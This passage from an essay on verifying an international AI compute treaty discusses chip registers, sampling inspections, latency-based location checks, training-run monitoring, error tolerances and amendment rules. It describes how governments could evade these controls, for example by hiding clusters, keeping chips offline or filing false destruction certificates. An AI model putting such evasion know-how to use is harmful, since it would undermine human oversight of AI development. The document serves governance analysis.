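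Inspectors could also check one manufacturer's records against another's. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and an H100 uses five stacks of it. Suppose the memory makers had shipped 50.5 million stacks and the chipmakers reported 10 million chips of this kind. The missing 500,000 stacks would be enough for another 100,000 chips. Some of those stacks would turn out to be scrap, so inspectors would need records of faulty parts too.

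The supply chain in China is harder to check in this way, because inspectors would need access to Chinese factories. The 1987 INF Treaty, which banned American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range, is a precedent for such access. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Chips are harder to monitor than missiles, because thousands fit into one truck and an inspector can't tell from the outside what a chip does.

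### Visiting the sites

Inspections need no new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware, and physical inspection is the only verification method it rates as fully ready for use.

Inspectors don't have to look at every chip. They can pick serial numbers at random from the register and ask to see those chips. The IAEA uses a formula of this kind for nuclear material:

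sample size = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

N is the number of chips declared, d is the number of missing chips the inspectors want to be able to detect, and β is the risk they accept of finding none of them. Suppose a country declares 10 million chips and the inspectors accept a 5% risk. If 100,000 chips are not where the register lists them, the inspectors need to check only 300. If just 80 are missing, they need to check about 370,000.

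Sampling can detect registered chips that are missing from their declared site, but not chips that were never declared. An owner might also move chips from one site to the next ahead of the inspectors. Seals make this harder because they show whether anyone has opened a server rack since the last visit. The IAEA has more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras at nuclear sites.

Between visits, the chips could help to confirm their location. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded message and measures how long the reply takes. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 300 km away. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method could show that a chip sold to Malaysia is not in Beijing. It could hardly show which building the chip is in, and a smuggler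 would evade it by keeping the chip offline.

After the first count, inspectors have to follow the changes:

expected stock = last count + chips received − chips sent away − chips destroyed

The Scher draft requires 14 days' notice of every transfer and lets inspectors watch. Certifying the destruction of old chips would be a lot of work. A country with 10 million chips that each last four years would retire about 7,000 a day. If 1% of the certificates were false, 25,000 chips would disappear from the register every year.

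### Checking what the chips do

A ceiling on a country's chips requires little more than these steps. A limit on training runs also requires inspectors to know what the chips are doing, and this is where most of the missing technology is. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to find out:

| Method | What it could establish | State of development |
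|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chip | Which programs, models and data the chip used | Some exist, but they would not yet stop a determined government |
| Taps on the cables between chips | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | Needs research and new equipment |
| Sensors for power use and similar signals | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Needs research and new equipment |
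| Whistleblower programmes | That someone is hiding a site or a training run | Available now; depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Available now; depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Undeclared sites or training | Available now; other countries can't easily check the findings |

The methods that could measure a training run precisely aren't ready yet. An H100 already has counters that record its operations, but they are meant for finding faults, and owners can access them through the chip's built-in software. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take between 18 months and four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. If the work began now, a treaty could start relying on them between 2032 and 2034.

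Software can already recognise AI training from a data centre's power use and network traffic. In one test, it was right 95% of the time across ten model designs. But the operators in such tests were not trying to disguise their work, and nobody has systematically tested the software against operators who do. Even in an honest country, if the software wrongly flagged 5% of 1,000 ordinary sites, inspectors would have 50 false alarms to investigate.

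Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Five thousand H100s running for 90 days at 40% utilisation perform about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Their methods would therefore suit a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP much better than a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, which a far smaller project could break.

If inspectors can't tell what a site is doing, they can have it switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this a reliable last resort, because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one point and inspectors can confirm that it stays off. A shutdown would also be very expensive for the owner, so governments that want to keep their data centres running have a good reason to pay for better meters.

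### How much error is too much

Suppose a country holds 10 million H100-equivalents and the count is accurate to 1%. This sounds good, but 100,000 H100-equivalents could be missing. At 40% utilisation, they could perform this much work in 90 days:

100,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is about 300 times the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. The chips could reach the ban level in seven hours, or in 293 days if the ban were set at 10²⁷ FLOP.

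Nuclear inspectors have long had a similar problem. The IAEA calls the difference between a plant's records and its physical stock "material unaccounted for". In a plant that handles plutonium as a liquid or powder, the difference is rarely zero, because some of the material sticks to the pipes and no measurement is exact. The agency judges the difference against a "significant quantity" (8 kg for plutonium), which is roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb.

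Japan designed its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho to separate about 8 tons of plutonium a year. A 1% error would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. In a laboratory with 100 kg, a 1% error would be 1 kg, which is too little for a bomb.

An AI treaty could define its significant quantity as the number of H100-equivalents needed to break the training ban within a year. At 40% utilisation, this is about 80,000 for a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP and 80 for a ban at 10²⁴. The next table shows how accurate a count would have to be to detect that many missing chips. The first and last rows use the rough totals for the United States and for Chinese companies.

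| Total, H100-equivalents | 1% of the total | Accuracy needed for a ban at 10²⁷ | Accuracy needed for a ban at 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4 million | 144,000 | 0.6% | 0.0006% |
| 10 million | 100,000 | 0.8% | 0.0008% |
| 2.8 million | 28,000 | 2.9% | 0.003% |

A 1% tolerance would be too loose for the United States under the higher ban and stricter than necessary for China. It would also let the United States lose track of five times as many chips as China. The parties should therefore set the tolerance as a number of H100-equivalents, the same for everyone, and work out each party's percentage from it.

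Unlike plutonium, chips are separate objects with serial numbers, so a careful inventory can in principle be exact. Most of the error would come from chips that were never recorded, either because someone smuggled them or because the records of old sales are poor. Those errors are still very large. ChinaTalk's low and high estimates of China's total differ by 3 million, almost 40 times the larger significant quantity.

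The count also can't show whether the missing chips could work together. A hundred thousand chips scattered across thousands of offices with poor records are mostly a nuisance, but the same number in one hidden data center could be a serious violation. Inspectors would have to explain each large gap individually, as the IAEA does.

No national inventory is likely to be accurate enough for a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues' proposal would have to rely mainly on whistleblowers, intelligence and its ban on research.

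### Who does the inspecting

The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University has a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. Andersson Sundén and colleagues used it to study who carries out inspections. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. In treaties with many parties, an international organisation supplied the inspectors 47% of the time, about ten times the rate for two-party treaties. Organisations also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as countries that inspected each other.

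All ten clauses in the database that forbid interference with another country's satellites and other surveillance come from two-party treaties, as do all seven bans on concealment. The Scher draft would put both rules into a treaty open to every country, which would be new.

These figures describe what governments agreed to, not which arrangement worked better. Two-party treaties in this period were also mostly between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia, so the 95% partly reflects the habits of two governments. The pattern still makes sense, because two countries can arrange visits to each other, while fifty would have 1,225 pairs to organise.

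The Scher draft combines the two approaches. An international technical body keeps the register, but it must pass all its information to the American and Chinese governments, which also check compliance themselves. Andersson Sundén and colleagues prefer a new organisation with its own inspectors. It might have trouble hiring them, since inspectors at the existing nuclear and chemical agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior AI engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. This hiring problem would matter less for counting chips, which a well-trained technician can do, than for judging whether a training run matches its owner's description.

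The amount of work depends on the minimum size of the sites to be checked. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 checks a year at more than 1,300 facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts in 2023. An agency about the size of the IAEA could probably cover these. There were 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough power for about 100 H100s. Many of them have no AI chips, but someone would have to find out which.

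### The objection that China would cheat

A common objection to such a treaty is that China would cheat while the United States complied. Employees of American AI companies talk a lot and the press is free to report what they say, so a large secret project would probably leak. The Chinese government controls the press and could punish anyone who talked. Baker and colleagues accept that a state could end up at a strategic disadvantage if it restrains itself and its rival does not.

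The objection has some historical support. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the Biological Weapons Convention, but the Soviet Union kept a large secret weapons programme. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that Boris Yeltsin later admitted this. In 2019 the United States left the INF Treaty, saying that Russia had violated it.

But neither treaty had inspections at the time. The Biological Weapons Convention never had any, and those under the INF Treaty ended in 2001. Under START I, the two sides carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years, and no comparable secret arsenal has come to light. These cases suggest that governments cheat on agreements that nobody checks, which is a reason to insist on inspections.

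However, inspectors at declared sites would not find a hidden one. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a government actively concealed its clusters, outsiders could not rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the larger ones would be difficult to hide. Electricity use would not necessarily reveal them, because a steady load of 10 megawatts is not unusual. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of which use up to 500 megawatts. Foreign inspectors would also need the local power company's help to see the electricity records.

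Several weak methods together might still deter a government. Suppose each of the six methods had a 30% chance of exposing a hidden project. If they were fully independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 88%, or 66% with only the three available today. The methods would not be fully independent, though, because a government that is good at silencing whistleblowers is probably also good at preparing its staff for interviews.

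If one of these methods raises a suspicion, the Scher draft provides for a challenge inspection, with access to the site within 24 hours and up to 20 such inspections per country each year. But requiring the consent of the whole executive council leaves a serious gap, since the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own sites.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it, but no country has ever requested such an inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual readings from monitoring equipment should trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation.

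Scher and colleagues also argue that cheating would be pointless, since a superintelligence that escaped control would harm the cheater as much as anyone else. This argument would deter cheating only if both governments believed it. A government that saw advanced AI mainly as a source of power would still be tempted to cheat.

China would have its own doubts. The United States has about five times as many chips, so the same small percentage error would hide more of them. It also has classified data centres, and it withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

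The strength of the objection depends on the limit. A government could plausibly hide 80 chips, which would be enough to break a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP within a year. But it would have to hide hundreds of thousands of chips, along with their power stations and staff, to gain much from exceeding a national ceiling of 8 million.

### How the limits drift

If inspectors track all new chips, a government can't add to a hidden stock after the treaty begins. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think the search for hidden chips matters mainly at the start. Any chips already hidden would wear out, but better algorithms could make them more useful in the meantime.

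Suppose a government hides 100,000 H100s, a quarter of the original number fails each year, and training becomes three times as efficient every year. After three years, only 25,000 chips are left, but they can do what 675,000 could have done at the start:

25,000 × 3³ = 675,000

The same drift affects every limit on training. After three years, 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough to train a model that used to take 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To keep the ban's original effect, the parties would have to lower its threshold from 10²⁴ to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP.

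Lowering the limit to keep up with better algorithms would also make it harder to check. For a ban that starts at 10²⁷ FLOP, the number of H100s needed to break it within a year would fall in proportion, from 80,000 to 10,000 in less than two years. A cluster of 10,000 is about the smallest that satellites can reliably find. The threefold yearly gain is only one of several estimates, and a ban on research might slow it, but even if the gain were twofold each year, the number would reach 10,000 in three years.

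As chips improve, a ceiling in H100-equivalents permits fewer of them, because it limits total computing speed. A ceiling of 8 million allows 8 million H100s or, at the 4-bit rate of 3.79 H100s per B300, about 2.1 million B300s. Inspectors would have fewer chips to count, but each missing B300 would account for almost four times as much computing speed as a missing H100. A cluster would also be easier to hide, because about 21,000 B300s would equal 80,000 H100s and use little more than half as much electricity.

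The unit does not have to change when the last H100 wears out, since it is only a number, but it may need to change if developers start using the chips differently. Suppose the parties had counted chips at 16 bits, then switched to 4 bits because developers had begun training large models at that precision. A country with a million B300s would immediately go from a total of 2.28 million to 3.79 million without buying anything, and might exceed its ceiling. The parties could apply the new rate only to chips made after the change, but identical chips would then count differently for a few years, until the older ones wore out.

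### Who changes the limits

In the Scher draft, the technical body would test the models it had monitored and propose new thresholds if they were more capable than expected. Its director could also make temporary changes in an emergency. All parties would meet to review the agreement three years after it takes effect and every three years after that.

Three years between conferences is short by the standards of arms control. The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty meet every five years and have never amended it. But if training became three times as efficient each year, it would be 27 times as efficient after three years and 243 times as efficient after five. Conferences are better suited to questthat change slowly, such as how many chips each country may own.

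The parties could instead write a schedule into the treaty, under which the training limit falls by a fixed factor every year. The main drawback is that nobody knows the right factor. The advantage is what happens if the parties disagree:

| Method | How soon the limit can change | If the parties can't agree |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency change by the technical body | At once | The old limit returns after 30 days |
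| Review conference | Every three years | The old limit stays |
| Fixed schedule | Every year | The limit keeps falling |

Under the first two methods, a single government with a veto can keep a limit that better algorithms have made too loose, but under the schedule it can only stop the others from raising the limit. Governments that fear AI would prefer the schedule, while those that mainly fear losing AI's benefits would prefer to keep the old limit.

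The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, compromises between these positions. Its parties first try to agree on tighter limits for chemicals it already covers. If they fail, a two-thirds majority that includes most rich and most developing countries can adopt the limits for everyone. This works with almost 200 parties, but an executive council of two couldn't settle a disagreement this way, because any majority would have to be unanimous.

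Finke considers when the parties should instead relax a limit. He compares possible conditions by how accurately they reflect the danger, how easily everyone can verify them, how much freedom they leave to governments and whether earlier treaties used them successfully. An expiry date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but it has little to do with whether AI has become safe. Progress in safety research would reflect the danger much more accurately, but experts disagree about how much is enough.

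Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limit. These would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. This arrangement gives the organisation time to learn, but a party that wants the limit to end would have a reason to reject every proposal. He acknowledges that developers might spend the last years preparing for the expiry date.

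His plan also has to account for efficiency gains, which loosen a fixed compute limit over time. If the parties left a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP unchanged for five years and efficiency tripled every year, it would permit models that would have taken 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP when the parties signed, a 243-fold relaxation without a vote. A treaty that relaxes its limit only when certain conditions hold would need to lower the number regularly until they do.

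Finke and Scher disagree most about how a country should leave the agreement. Finke would let a government withdraw after four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. He is thinking of a country outside the agreement that suddenly buys enough chips to catch up, and four months is about the fastest that anyone has built a frontier data centre. The Scher draft requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing country must hand over or disable all its large clusters. That protects the countries that stay, but a government that leaves because it has decided it needs its data centres seems unlikely to give them up. North Korea kept its nuclear facilities when it announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.
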